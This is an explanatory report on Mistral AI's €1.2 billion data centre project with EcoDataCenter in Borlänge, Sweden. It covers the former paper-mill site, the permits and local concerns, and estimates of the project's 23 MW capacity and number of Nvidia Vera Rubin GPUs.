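# Mistral's data centres in Borlänge, Sweden: site, capacity and partners

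## What did Mistral announce in February 2026?

On 11 February 2026, the French AI model developer Mistral AI and the Swedish data centre builder and operator EcoDataCenter announced that they would jointly develop AI computing capacity in Borlänge, a town in central Sweden. They said the investment would be €1.2 billion and the data centre would open in 2027. EcoDataCenter had broken ground in September 2025 on the site, which used to hold a paper mill. The project is Mistral's first investment in AI infrastructure outside France.

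EcoDataCenter (2026) published the joint press release, which is still the main first-hand account of the deal. According to the release, EcoDataCenter will design, build and operate the underlying infrastructure, meaning the buildings and their electrical and cooling equipment, and Mistral will install the computers. In this arrangement, called colocation, the provider guarantees electricity and cooling, while the customer brings its own machines and decides what runs on them.

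The machines in Borlänge will use Vera Rubin, a generation of hardware from the American chip company Nvidia that pairs Vera processors with Rubin GPUs. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that performs many simple calculations at once. Engineers first made GPUs to draw images, but the chips also suit the arithmetic inside AI models. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers using enormous amounts of data, which can occupy thousands of GPUs for weeks or months. Inference means running the finished model each time somebody asks it something. The companies wrote that the facility would support the "development and operation" of Mistral's next models, so they seem to intend it for both training and inference, though they gave no proportions.

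They also promised a "fully European AI stack", meaning all the layers of an AI service, from the building up to the model. The data centre operator and the model maker are European, and the data will be stored in Europe, but the GPUs are not European.

### Mistral's move into computing

Former researchers from Google's DeepMind and from Meta launched Mistral in early 2023 as a European rival to OpenAI, as Fortune (2025) recounted. Its best-known product at that time was Le Chat, a chatbot along the lines of ChatGPT. Mistral got its computing from other companies. It has used the clouds of Microsoft and Google, and has been a customer of CoreWeave, an American company that rents out GPUs, and of Scaleway, a French cloud provider. Those details come from BeBeez's *French AI firm Mistral signs $1.2bn deal to build EcoDataCenter facility* (2026), a repost of a story from the trade publication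 Datacenter Dynamics. (The dollar sign in the headline is a slip: €1.2 billion was about $1.4 billion.)

In June 2025 Mistral announced Mistral Compute, a business that rents out computing capacity together with Mistral's models and software (Mistral AI, *Mistral Compute*, 2025). Customers can rent bare servers and run everything themselves, use a platform that Mistral manages, or choose something in between. Part of Mistral's explanation was that GPUs were expensive and scarce and the software tools for them patchy, so it had built its own platform for training models and could now sell access to it. It also made the political argument that two or three powerful companies should not own the infrastructure of AI. The launch partners included BNP Paribas, Orange, SNCF and Thales. Mistral said it would also continue to offer its models through the big cloud providers.

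When Mistral announced in February 2026 that it would expand to a second country, Sweden, its cloud business was less than a year old and had no outside customers. According to the timeline in *The frontier AI cloud*, Mistral AI's current web page for the service, the company approved the idea in April 2025 and received its first racks of GB200, an earlier Nvidia system, that July. The racks were in production use by February 2026, and the first external customers arrived in March.

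The €1.2 billion is also a large sum for a company of Mistral's size. According to Tech.eu's *Mistral boss calls for European unity in AI race*, Mistral was valued at around €11.7 billion at the time, and its chief executive and co-founder, Arthur Mensch, had said at Davos a few weeks earlier that revenue should top €1 billion in 2026. The companies did not say whether Mistral will pay the whole sum itself. If it does, it will spend about a tenth of its valuation, or roughly a year of expected revenue.

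### EcoDataCenter and its earlier tenants

EcoDataCenter comes from Falun, a city about 20 km from Borlänge. The company gives 2014 as its founding date, while Datacenter Dynamics says it started in 2015 as a joint venture between the local utility, Falu Energi & Vatten, and the data centre operator EcoDC AB. The later date probably refers to the Falun project, which became public in February 2015, when Data Center Knowledge's *Swedish Utility Behind Green Data Center Project* (2015) described the partnership. The first data centre in Falun opened in 2019.

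By then the company had a new main owner, the Nordic property investor Areim, which came in through one of its funds in 2018. EcoDataCenter announced that the fund had become its principal owner by subscribing to SEK 200 million of newly issued shares, so the money went to the company, not to earlier shareholders. Areim later moved its holding into a fund devoted to data centres, Nordic Property News reported. EcoDataCenter is therefore as much a property investment as a technology company, and its institutional investors expect income from tenants.

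EcoDataCenter says BMW became its largest customer in 2020, but the tenants that matter most for Borlänge are AI companies. DeepL, a German machine translation company, signed a multi-year agreement in 2021. CoreWeave followed in 2024 with plans for what EcoDataCenter called one of Europe's largest AI clusters, which are large groups of computers that work together on the same job. In April 2025 EcoDataCenter sold three other Swedish sites, two in Stockholm and one in Piteå. Datacenter Dynamics described the sale as a pivot to hyperscale, meaning very large data centres with very large customers. EcoDataCenter has since secured land for a third campus, a 150 MW site at Smedjebacken, according to W.Media's *EcoDataCenter secures land for third Swedish data center campus*.

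CoreWeave rents space from EcoDataCenter, fills it with GPUs and rents out the GPUs. Mistral has been one of its customers. In Borlänge, Mistral will rent directly from EcoDataCenter, as CoreWeave does in Falun.

### What a megawatt measures

The data centre industry describes size in megawatts (MW) rather than floor area or number of machines. Megawatts measure power, the rate at which a site uses electricity. One megawatt is a million watts, about what 500 electric kettles draw when boiling at once. This measure suits AI because GPUs draw so much electricity and give off so much heat that the power supply usually limits how many a building can hold.

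IT capacity and grid capacity are different quantities, though people use the same unit for both. IT capacity is the power available to the computers. Grid capacity is the most power the whole site may draw from the electricity network, which also has to cover cooling, lighting and losses. An operator may hold grid capacity for years before it has buildings that could use it.

At Falun, EcoDataCenter arranged much more power than it needed for the capacity it was building. The original data centre had 2 MW, according to Datacenter Dynamics (DCD), and DeepL's agreement initially covered 3 MW. In 2024 the Nordic Investment Bank lent EcoDataCenter SEK 280 million, mostly towards another 24 MW at the site (NIB, 2024). EcoDataCenter had arranged 80 MW for Falun after a joint project with the utility and the grid company Ellevio, into which it put about SEK 50 million. It described that supply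 as a means of future expansion. Data Center Map's directory entry *EcoDataCenter 1* lists the 80 MW as power for "electricity and cooling", so not all of it could go to computers, even at a full site.

The figure most often reported for the Borlänge campus is 250 MW, with a possible 600 MW later. That is the power for EcoDataCenter's whole development, and Mistral takes only part of it.

For comparison, Mistral is developing a 40 MW cluster in France with Scaleway, and has a venture with the French state investment bank Bpifrance, the Emirati fund MGX and Nvidia for 1,400 MW around Paris. Mistral says it aims to have 1,000 MW across the European Union by 2030.

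### One data centre or several

Reports differed on whether Mistral had announced one data centre or several. Inti Landauro of Reuters wrote of "new data centres". Tech.eu used the plural in its first paragraph and the singular further down. W.Media's *Mistral AI and EcoDataCenter invest €1.2 billion in Swedish AI Data Center* (2026) described one. The confusion came from the companies' own release, in which they announced "an AI-Focused data center" in the first sentence and "AI-specialized data centers" in the second.

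Mistral's project can fairly be described as one data centre or two, because it involves two buildings on a single site. Baxtel's *EcoDataCenter*, a trade directory entry, describes a campus of up to nine data centre buildings, with the first two due in 2027, and records that Mistral has leased nearly all the IT capacity in those two. The plural "data centres" does not mean that Mistral has sites elsewhere in Sweden or that all nine buildings are for its use.

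### Investment or lease

Sources describe the deal as either an investment or a lease, and the difference matters because it bears on who owns what. The companies jointly announced a "strategic, long-term investment" in Sweden's digital infrastructure, without saying which of them was the investor. Their release does not use the words "lease" or "colocation". Landauro reported that Mistral would invest the €1.2 billion, while W.Media reported in its headline that both companies would invest it. According to Datacenter Dynamics, Mistral was to lease capacity from a colocation provider. Data Center Map's *EcoDataCenter Borlänge* also files the February deal under "Lease" and lists Mistral as a tenant, and Baxtel names EcoDataCenter as the owner of the building.

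A colocation deal can involve both a lease and investment. The tenant typically pays rent over several years and also invests in the computers it puts in the rented space, while the landlord invests in the buildings. Any of this spending could count as money for Sweden's digital infrastructure, and €1.2 billion could in principle cover several combinations of it.

Mistral appears to be leasing the buildings in Sweden, so "Mistral will invest in new data centres" probably does not mean that it will own them. Neither company has published the contract, and the evidence for a lease comes from trade journalists and directories, but a lease fits the division of labour in the release and what Mistral has done elsewhere. Alsop (2026), in *Mistral AI leverages Digital Realty to expand its AI services across Europe*, reported a similar arrangement near Paris, where the data centre company Digital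 Realty is to host a 10 MW Mistral cluster on its own campus.

### What the companies left out

For a project of this size the release has few numbers. Apart from the date of the announcement there are two, the €1.2 billion and the year 2027. Four omissions make the deal hard to assess:

- The companies gave no capacity in megawatts, only "large-scale AI compute". Mensch supplied a figure himself on the same day, when he told the Techarena conference in Sweden that the facility would have 23 MW.
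- They named the type of GPU but not the quantity. Any count in circulation is therefore an estimate, which somebody has worked out from the power or from the money.
- They called the investment "long-term" and did not say how long the contract runs. Without that, nobody outside can turn a total into a yearly cost, or tell when Mistral would be free to leave.
- They did not divide the sum. It could be mainly GPUs or it could include many years of rent and electricity, and the release has no indication of how much each company will contribute.

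The opening date is also imprecise. The companies gave a year but no month, and "open" could mean either that EcoDataCenter has handed over the finished building or that Mistral's computers have started running in it. Those two dates may not be close together, because installing and testing a large cluster takes time.

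## Where is the site, and what was there before?

The Borlänge campus is in Kvarnsveden, a district about 4 km north of the town centre. Borlänge has around 52,000 people and is some 200 km northwest of Stockholm. Peter Michelson, EcoDataCenter's chief executive, has talked of connecting the campus to the company's Falun site so that customers could build very large clusters.

The river Dalälven runs about 150 m east of the campus. A switchyard, a heating plant and industrial railway tracks lie between the two, and the energy company Fortum runs a hydropower station in the river. Farmland and homes lie to the north, a school and more homes to the southwest, and houses and a nature reserve across the road to the west. These details come from *Släckvattenutredning* (2026), a study by the fire consultancy Briab of where water from fire-fighting would go. EcoDataCenter commissioned it for a permit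 application.

### The paper mill and the battery factory

The forestry company Stora Enso and its predecessors made paper on the site for more than 120 years. A stormwater study for the same application by the engineering consultancy Sweco, *Dagvattenutredning inför ansökan om tillstånd enligt miljöbalken för anläggande och drift* (2026), dates the mill's operation from 1898 to 2021, while the trade publication Industry and Energy gives 1900 as the opening year. Stora Enso announced the closure in April 2021, according to Smart City Sweden's *Northvolt is building a battery factory in Borlänge*, and about 400 people lost their jobs.

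The Swedish battery maker Northvolt signed a letter of intent for the site in February 2022. It planned to keep most of the buildings and use them to make battery cells and cathode material, the active ingredient of the positive electrode. Production was to start by the end of 2024 with up to 1,000 employees. Stora Enso's country manager, Per Lyrvall, said in Northvolt's statement that his company had been looking for an owner who would benefit the local community. Stora Enso apparently accepted a lower price for this reason. In an interview for *Swedes fear Northvolt site will become a data centre*, a 2024 article in the battery trade magazine BEST, Erik Nises, the Social Democrat who chairs Borlänge's municipal board, said that Stora Enso had turned down higher bids.

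Northvolt first postponed the factory to 2026 or 2027. Then, on 17 June 2024, its chief executive, Peter Carlsson, telephoned Nises to say the board had cancelled it. Nises was angry, and told BEST that Borlänge had almost run out of industrial land and that he feared a data centre company would take the whole site and create few jobs. He said Northvolt might have a legal right to sell to whomever it liked, "but no moral right". He also complained to the newspaper Dagens Industri that Northvolt had long planned a sale without being open about it, according to Nordic Property News' *Northvolt pulls out of factory plans in Borlänge*.

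### How EcoDataCenter got the land

The municipality ended up buying the site itself. Baxtel names the buyer as Fastighets AB Hushagen, a municipal property company. Within months the municipality sold about 20 hectares to EcoDataCenter for SEK 400 million (then about $39 million). Data Center Dynamics, which cited the municipality for the price, reported that the land was around a third of a 60-hectare site.

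EcoDataCenter announced the purchase as complete, but the agreements still needed the municipal council's approval. The council was due to vote on 10 September 2024, according to the announcement reprinted in Digitalisation World's *EcoDataCenter announces new mega campus*. The sale evidently went through, because the municipality's 2026 planning documents name EcoDC Borlänge AB, an EcoDataCenter company, as the property's owner.

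The second purchase is less well documented. When EcoDataCenter (2025) announced the start of construction that September, it said it had signed an exclusive agreement to acquire more land at the site, but gave no area or price. Baxtel reports about 20 hectares bought from the municipality for SEK 200 million, but does not link these figures to a contract or council decision.

Documents on the municipality's website support part of this. Briab confirms that EcoDataCenter acquired more land next to the construction site in autumn 2025, so the agreement did lead to a purchase. However, Briab says this added only about 10 hectares to the operating area, the land covered by the permit application. The two figures can both be right, because EcoDataCenter also owns land outside the operating area, including the mill's old water treatment plant. A 40-hectare holding would also fit with the 33 hectares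 that Sweco gives for the enlarged operating area. Baxtel is still the only source for the price of SEK 200 million. If the price is correct, EcoDataCenter paid about SEK 1,000 per square metre in the second purchase, half the rate it paid in the first.

### Acres or hectares

EcoDataCenter's 2024 announcement mistakenly described the site as "over 20 acres", which is only about 8 hectares. ITPro's *Sweden's biggest data center planned for 2027* repeated the mistake, as did Roschier (2024), the law firm that advised EcoDataCenter on the purchase.

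The right unit is hectares. EcoDataCenter's page about the site gives the land as 200,000 square metres, which is 20 hectares, or about 49 acres. The drainage study *Dagvattenutredning EcoDC Borlänge AB* (Johansson and Engström, 2024) gives a similar figure of about 22 hectares for the original operating area. Whoever wrote the announcement in English probably swapped the units. Baxtel's figure of 99 acres is larger because it covers both purchases, about 40 hectares in all.

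Sources also give different sizes for the whole mill site. Data Center Dynamics gave 60 hectares, which fits its statement that EcoDataCenter bought a third. BEST gave 89 hectares and Nordic Property News gave 900,000 square metres (90 hectares), both for what Northvolt owned. The municipality may have been counting a smaller area when it resold the land, but this is a guess. EcoDataCenter now has about two thirds of the site if the smaller figure is right, and less than half if the larger one is, which affects how much is left for other companies.

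### What the environmental permit covers

Under Swedish law, a data centre that runs on grid electricity does not itself need an environmental permit, but its reserve generators do. They burn fuel to keep the computers running when the grid fails, and a large data centre has enough of them to count as a substantial combustion plant.

EcoDC Borlänge AB therefore applied to the land and environment court at Nacka, near Stockholm, for permission to build and run reserve generators "with associated data centre". Nacka tingsrätt's *Kungörelse* (2025), the court's public notice of 4 March, gave people a month to comment. Sweden's weather agency, SMHI, replied in its *Yttrande över Kungörelse* (2025). It asked how the company's consultants had calculated their rainfall figure and pointed out that newer air quality data showed higher peaks than the 2019 data they had used. It did not oppose the project.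 The court granted the permit on 10 September 2025, two weeks before EcoDataCenter broke ground.

The permit allows generators with a total fuel input of up to 760 MW. Diesel generators turn roughly 40% of their fuel energy into electricity, so this corresponds to about 300 MW of electrical output. The 760 MW figure therefore isn't directly comparable with the 250 MW that EcoDataCenter has announced for the campus, and it doesn't show how much computing Mistral will have.

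EcoDataCenter states on its site page that all environmental permits "have been approved". This is true of the first stage only. In 2026 another subsidiary, EcoDC 2 AB, was preparing an application for a much larger campus, with these differences from the first one:

| | First permit | New application |
|---|---|---|
| Operating area | about 22 hectares | about 33 hectares |
| Data centre buildings | 5 planned | 13 planned |
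| Reserve generators, fuel input | up to 760 MW | up to 2,700 MW |

The new plan has about 280 generators, averaging just under 10 MW of fuel input each, or perhaps 4 MW of electrical output. They would run mainly on HVO, a diesel substitute made from vegetable oils and waste fats. The site would store around 8,000 cubic metres of HVO or ordinary diesel in double-walled tanks.

The number of planned buildings has changed several times. EcoDataCenter's 2024 renderings showed up to nine, a figure trade directories still use. Johansson and Engström worked with five, all in the northern part of the site, with the south left unchanged. The new application has 13 across the whole site, and buildings and pavement would cover about 95% of the ground.

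Construction began in the north, so the first two buildings, which will house Mistral's computers, should be there. In spring 2026 Briab counted four buildings under construction, while the municipality described three halls with building permits where work had started or was about to start. Either way, the existing permit covers these first buildings, so Mistral does not need the court to approve the expansion before moving in.

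### What the mill left behind

EcoDataCenter's site was previously a paper mill. By December 2024 the previous owners had demolished nearly everything, and the only building still standing in the operating area was PM12. Most of what the company can use is around and under the old factory.

A paper mill needs a lot of electricity, water and transport, so the site already had a direct connection to the power grid, a railway and a water supply. Nises called the site a "jewel in the crown" of Swedish industry for this reason. Roads, district heating, sewers and data cables also reach the property. EcoDataCenter says much of the groundwork is complete and advertises the nearby hydropower, the river water for cooling and the heating plants.

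Northvolt never opened its factory, but while it owned the site, the municipality adopted a new zoning plan for the northern part. The plan took effect in October 2023 and allows a building about 43 m high. EcoDataCenter got its building permits for the first halls under this plan. Without it, the company might have had to wait for a zoning change before building that high.

The old treatment plant may also be used to contain polluted water from a fire. Sweco found four tanks there with a combined capacity of 14,000 cubic metres, and proposed routing the campus's rainwater through one of them. In a fire, staff could close the outlet to keep polluted water out of the river. Briab calculated that the worst fire would produce about 250 cubic metres of such water, and the smallest tank could hold six times that amount.

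The mill also left pollution in the soil, where surveys since 2007 have found varying levels of metals, chlorophenols and PAHs, a group of compounds that form when oil or wood burns. Rainwater soaking into the ground could wash these into the groundwater or the Dalälven, so Sweco advised against the usual method of letting it drain away on site and recommended sealed pipes and a planted filter bed instead. EcoDataCenter has to clean up the ground in stages as it builds, in consultation with the county administrative board, which supervises the site.

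### The municipality and the neighbours

Nises feared a data centre in 2024. About a year later, when construction started in September 2025, he said in EcoDataCenter's press release that the municipality valued what the company brought and was pleased that work could begin so soon.

The terms of the first sale may partly explain this. By buying the site from Northvolt and reselling only part of it, the municipality avoided what Nises had warned of, a single data centre company taking the whole site. EcoDataCenter also agreed to put SEK 75 million into infrastructure on and around the site. ITPro reported that the municipal utility, Borlänge Energi, expected about 200 long-term jobs, plus around 400 people working on construction and development over seven to ten years. That is half as many permanent jobs as the mill had when it closed and a fifth of what Northvolt promised. The estimate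 predates the second land purchase, which brought the campus closer to what Nises had feared.

The municipality is now considering another change for EcoDataCenter, on a strip of about 1.2 hectares beside Kvarnsvedsvägen. The current plan, which dates from the paper mill, allows buildings 5 to 10 m high. EcoDataCenter wants to build up to 35 m high so that large halls can extend across the strip. Borlänge kommun's preliminary assessment, *Undersökning av betydande miljöpåverkan* (2026), acknowledges that industrial buildings could then stand 60 m closer to homes than before. It lists noise, light, shadow and the view among the negative effects, and about 30 trees would be removed. It still concludes that the change would have no significant environmental impact, mainly because the land is already industrial and the stricter questions belong in the environmental permit.

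Noise is the most concrete problem for the neighbours. With all 13 buildings at full capacity, the calculated level at the nearest home, in Sjöberget, is 44 decibels, above the national night-time guideline of 40. Most of the noise would come from the cooling equipment on the buildings. Quieter coolers, screens on the roofs or a different layout could bring the level down to 40, according to Borlänge kommun's *Detaljplan för del av Kvarnsveden 3:392*, the description of the proposed zoning plan. If every generator ran at once, the noise would exceed the guidelines at any hour, but the municipality expects this to be rare. Power cuts in the area totalled less than three hours over the previous ten years.

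Residents and the school are also close to a store of ammonia, which is used in the cooling machines and is poisonous to breathe. Consultants modelled three kinds of leak for the permit application. They thought a small leak fairly likely at some point in the plant's life and a complete pipe rupture improbable. They rated the risk as low in all three cases, provided that EcoDataCenter maintains the machines properly and, for the largest leak, has strict routines for anyone working on them. Those conditions are for the court to examine, and they concern the full campus more than the two buildings Mistral will use first.

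### The earlier "EcoDataCenter 2"

In older news, "EcoDataCenter 2" can mean a different site. EcoDataCenter now uses the name for its Borlänge campus, but in April 2023 it used it for a planned site in Östersund, a city much further north. That project was to have 150 MW, with a first phase of 20 MW in 2026. Data Center Dynamics still used the name for Östersund in its 2024 article about the Borlänge land purchase.

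Östersund is a separate project with its own permit. Östersunds tingsrätt's *Dom* (2025), a court judgment of 23 June, allows EcoDC Östersund AB to build and run a data centre with reserve generators there. The capacity figures and opening dates for "EcoDataCenter 2" in articles from 2023 therefore do not apply to Borlänge, where EcoDataCenter did not yet own land.

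## How much computing capacity will Mistral have, and on what hardware?

Mistral is due to have 23 MW at Borlänge, less than a tenth of the power EcoDataCenter has announced for the campus. Neither company has said how many GPUs that will run. An estimate based on Nvidia's power figures for Vera Rubin is 6,000 to 7,000, but different assumptions give about 5,300 to 9,200.

### Which megawatts are Mistral's

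Six power figures for the site are in circulation, and only one of them is for Mistral alone.

| Figure | What it describes | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 23 MW | Mistral's part | Mensch, February 2026 |
| 24 MW | IT capacity of the first two buildings | Baxtel, 2026 |
| 250 MW | Power available to the campus at launch | EcoDataCenter, September 2025 |
| 600 MW | Power the campus might have later | EcoDataCenter, September 2025 |
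| At least 240 MW | Older figure for the campus | EcoDataCenter, 2024 |
| Up to 360 MW | Older figure for the possible total | Borlänge Energi, 2024 |

Mensch called his figure "quite significant" and said it could serve many businesses, as Tech.eu reported.

When construction started, EcoDataCenter said the campus would "have access to" 250 MW at launch. This seems to mean grid capacity, since only the first buildings are due in 2027. Baxtel expects growth towards 600 MW to take eight to ten years. Mistral's 23 MW is about 9% of 250 MW and 4% of 600 MW.

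The two older figures date from the first land purchase. EcoDataCenter promised "at least 240MW" when it announced the campus in 2024, and the utility Borlänge Energi said the site could reach 360 MW, according to Data Center Dynamics. A year later, EcoDataCenter gave figures of 250 and 600 MW. The change from 240 to 250 MW may only be a refinement. The increase from 360 to 600 MW is probably due to the larger site, since EcoDataCenter announced the new figure in the same press release as an agreement to buy more land, which it said would ensure additional capacity.

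### IT capacity or total power

Nobody has stated outright whether the 23 MW covers only the computers or everything in the buildings. Tech.eu wrote "23 MW power facility", which could mean either.

Mistral's 23 MW is probably IT capacity, but this isn't established. Baxtel is the only source that indicates either way. Its entry lists 24 MW of IT capacity for the first two buildings, with Mistral leasing 23 MW of it. That would be normal for colocation, where tenants usually rent by the power available to their machines. But Baxtel doesn't cite a contract, and its editors may have placed Mensch's number beside one of their own.

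For illustration, if cooling and other building loads added 15% to the computers' power use, a total of 23 MW would leave 20 MW for the computers.

The 24 MW figure also seems oddly low, at 12 MW per building. The first environmental permit allows reserve generators with roughly 300 MW of electrical output for five buildings, or about 60 MW each. Either the later buildings will be far larger than the first two, or the first two have more computing capacity than Baxtel lists. In the second case, Mistral would be taking a smaller share of that capacity, rather than nearly all of it.

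### What a Vera Rubin rack holds

Nvidia's main Vera Rubin product, the NVL72, is a rack, a cabinet of computing equipment about as tall as a wardrobe, that works as one large computer. It contains 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, the general-purpose processors that prepare data and coordinate the work. Each CPU sits with two GPUs in a unit Nvidia calls a superchip, so a rack has 36 superchips.

EcoDataCenter's release with Mistral mentions "Vera Rubin GPUs" without naming a model. Nvidia sells Rubin GPUs in NVL72 racks, in servers of eight, and in a four-GPU version for scientific computing. The NVL72 is the most likely choice for Borlänge because it is the version for training and running the largest models and because Mistral already operates racks of the previous generation.

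The 72 GPUs in a rack exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's own high-speed connection. Large models don't fit in one GPU's memory, so engineers split them across many GPUs, which constantly pass intermediate results to each other. A slow connection would leave the GPUs waiting. Data travels between racks over InfiniBand or Ethernet networks. According to Nvidia's product page for the NVL72, each GPU has 3 terabytes per second (TB/s) of NVLink bandwidth and 0.45 TB/s of network bandwidth, so the connection inside the rack is nearly seven times as fast.

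The same page gives these peak figures:

| | One Rubin GPU | One NVL72 rack |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 288 GB | 20.7 TB |
| Memory bandwidth | 19.2 TB/s | 1,400 TB/s |
| NVLink bandwidth | 3 TB/s | 216 TB/s |
| Training with 8-bit numbers | 17.5 petaflops | 1,260 petaflops |
| Training with 4-bit numbers | 35 petaflops | 2,520 petaflops |
| Inference with 4-bit numbers | 50 petaflops | 3,600 petaflops |

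A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second. Chips calculate faster with shorter, less precise numbers, so a performance figure means little without the number format. The inference figure is the most favourable because it assumes the chip can skip some multiplications by zero. The CPUs have up to 54 TB of their own memory, bringing the rack's total to about 75 TB.

Two of these figures are lower than in Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet, which listed 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 3.6 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth per GPU. The figures on the product page are 13% and 17% lower, respectively. The page is undated, but its figures are probably newer, since Nvidia marked the datasheet's values as preliminary. Many articles use the June figures, including a guide by the cloud company Spheron.

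Readers of older articles may also overcount the GPUs. Each Rubin GPU consists of two very large chips in one package, and Nvidia at first counted the chips, so Wccftech called the rack the "Vera Rubin NVL144". By January 2026 Nvidia had returned to the name NVL72 for the same rack, as Glenn Lockwood records in his notes on the hardware. Multiplying the number of racks in Borlänge by 144 gives twice as many GPUs as multiplying by 72.

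### How it differs from the previous generation

The previous generation is Blackwell, which Nvidia sells in racks called GB200 NVL72 and the newer GB300 NVL72. Mistral has both kinds in France. Lockwood and Wccftech both give figures that put a Vera Rubin rack at 3.3 times the performance of a GB300 rack. Blackwell racks also hold 72 GPUs each, so most of the gain comes from faster chips.

Nvidia claims larger gains over GB200. It says Vera Rubin can train a mixture-of-experts model, a type that uses only some of its parts for each token (a word or part of a word), with a quarter as many GPUs. For running models, it claims up to ten times as much output per megawatt and a tenth of the cost per token. These are the manufacturer's figures for favourable cases. The training figure is a projection, and the output and cost figures are for a single model, Kimi K2 Thinking from the Chinese company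 Moonshot AI. Mistral's largest French cluster uses the newer GB300, so Mistral's improvement should be smaller.

In June Nvidia also said that NVLink was twice as fast as in Blackwell. At the lower bandwidth listed on the product page, it is about two thirds faster.

Two other changes matter to a company that rents out computers. The parts slide into the rack without cables, which Nvidia says makes assembly and servicing up to 18 times faster. The hardware can also now protect data across a whole rack during processing, which Tom's Hardware described as an extension of Nvidia's "trusted execution environment". Customers could use this to keep their data and models private from whoever runs the servers.

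### How much power a rack needs

The best published power rating for a rack is 227 kilowatts (kW), from Nvidia's technical documentation for data centre operators. It applies to a setting called MaxP, which lets the GPUs use the most power. Nvidia describes such ratings as planning values, not predictions of what a rack will actually draw. The server maker Supermicro uses the same figure for its cooling equipment in *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*.

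Other sources give similar figures but are less direct. *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, by the French server maker 2CRSi, gives about 190 to 230 kW or more. Spheron traced the 190 and 230 kW figures to one analyst, Ming-Chi Kuo, and noted that the articles repeating them are not separate estimates. The 190 kW figure is for MaxQ, a setting that limits the GPUs' power to get more computing out of each watt.

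Some articles give a rack's power as 166 kW, which probably covers only the GPUs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*, Nvidia raised each GPU's power limit from 1.8 to 2.3 kW, which comes to 166 kW for 72 GPUs. The CPUs, switches and other parts would account for the remaining 61 kW.

### Estimating the number of GPUs

A basic estimate of the number of GPUs is the total power divided by the power each rack needs, multiplied by the 72 GPUs in a rack. 23 MW (23,000 kW) is enough for 115 racks, or 8,280 GPUs, at a round 200 kW per rack, and for 101 racks, or 7,272 GPUs, at Nvidia's figure of 227 kW.

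That is too many if the 23 MW also has to run network switches, storage and ordinary servers. Counting in Nvidia's standard blocks, called SuperPODs, can allow for this equipment. Lockwood describes a SuperPOD as eight racks with supporting equipment. Twelve blocks have 6,912 GPUs, and their racks need 21.8 MW, leaving 1.2 MW for everything else. Eleven blocks have 6,336 GPUs and leave 3 MW. If 23 MW is IT capacity and Mistral fills it with NVL72 racks, the cluster is probably near these two sizes.

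Supermicro plans more cautiously, allowing 5 MW for every 1,152 GPUs, although their 16 racks need only 3.6 MW. With the 5 MW allowance, 23 MW would be enough for about 5,300 GPUs.

The highest estimate comes from Nvidia's own marketing. Its product page lists 40,000 Rubin GPUs for a 100 MW data centre, which would mean 9,200 in 23 MW. This assumes MaxLPS, a system that shifts power to the racks that need it, since they seldom all peak together. Nvidia says training leaves less spare power to share than inference does, and Mistral seems to want Borlänge for both, so 9,200 is optimistic.

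| Assumption | Racks | Estimated GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro's ratio | about 74 | about 5,300 |
| 11 SuperPODs | 88 | 6,336 |
| 12 SuperPODs | 96 | 6,912 |
| 227 kW a rack, nothing else running | 101 | 7,272 |
| 200 kW a rack, nothing else running | 115 | 8,280 |
| Nvidia's ratio with MaxLPS | about 128 | about 9,200 |

If 23 MW is the total power, the GPU count is likely to be in the lower part of the range. If 20 MW of that is left for computers, it could power 88 racks at 227 kW each, or 6,336 GPUs, before any allowance for networks and storage.

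The choice of server model makes little difference to the number of GPUs. 2CRSi puts the power draw of an eight-GPU Rubin server at about 24 kW, so 23 MW could run 958 of them, with 7,664 GPUs. That is 5% more than the equivalent figure for NVL72 racks.

In a July 2026 release carried by the Australian newswire AAP, Mistral and Microsoft announced an agreement involving "thousands" of Vera Rubin GPUs. Every row of the table fits that description, so the companies' own statements don't narrow down the possibilities.

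### Checking against the French site

Public figures for the GPUs and power at Mistral's data centre in Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris, allow a partial check. Linklaters, the law firm that advised the banks financing the project, reports 13,800 GB300 GPUs and says they bring Mistral's powered capacity to 44 MW. Gide, which advised Mistral, reports the same number of GPUs.

Dividing the power by the number of GPUs gives 3.2 kW per GPU. At that rate, 23 MW in Borlänge would run about 7,200 GPUs, almost exactly what Nvidia's rack figure gives. The match is mostly a coincidence, because GB300 racks need much less power than Vera Rubin racks. *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 5*, a post on the Korean blog valley.town, puts GB300 racks at 120 to 140 kW. The source isn't strong, but if its figure is roughly right, 13,800 GPUs need only 23 to 27 MW, and at least 17 MW must be for something else.

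Some of the 44 megawatts is probably for older GPUs. Linklaters' wording suggests that the figure covers the whole company, and the timeline on Mistral AI's cloud page includes GB200 racks as well as GB300. But Nvidia describes "a new 44-megawatt data center", which suggests a single site. Both descriptions could be correct if the older racks are at the same site as the newer ones. In 2025 Mistral planned to use 18,000 Blackwell-generation chips at a data centre in Essonne, the department that includes Bruyères-le-Châtel, according to The Decoder's *Mistral AI launches Mistral Compute to deliver private AI infrastructure*.

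Divided among 18,000 GPUs, the French site's 44 MW comes to 2.4 kW each. The ratio is similar at a much larger campus in Texas, where the British company Nscale planned about 104,000 GB300 GPUs on 240 MW, or 2.3 kW each, according to GuruFocus' *Nscale Signs Landmark Deal with Microsoft for 200,000 NVIDIA GPUs*. So the 44 MW looks like the power for about 18,000 GPUs along with their cooling, networks and storage.

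On that reading, the French GPU racks need about 32 MW, and the other loads add roughly a third. If Mensch counted Borlänge's power the same way, about 17 MW of the 23 MW would go to GPU racks, enough for about 5,400 GPUs. That is close to Supermicro's ratio, and it is the best reason to take the lower end of the range seriously.

### What a cluster of this size could do

A cluster of 6,500 Rubin GPUs could train a medium-sized model in just under two days if the GPUs averaged a fifth of their 8-bit peak speed. This estimate assumes a mixture-of-experts model that uses 40 billion of its parameters (adjustable internal numbers) for each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens of text. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per token for each parameter in use, which gives a total of 3.6 × 10²⁴ calculations.

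The largest models would take longer to train. Nvidia's training projection is for a model with 10 trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens of text in one month. Assuming that 5% of the parameters are in use at a time, the same 6,500 GPUs would need about five months, and finishing within one month would take around 33,000 GPUs. Mistral could therefore train a very large model in Borlänge, but slowly, and the cluster could do little else in the meantime. These times cover only one successful run, and developers do many experiments before the final one.

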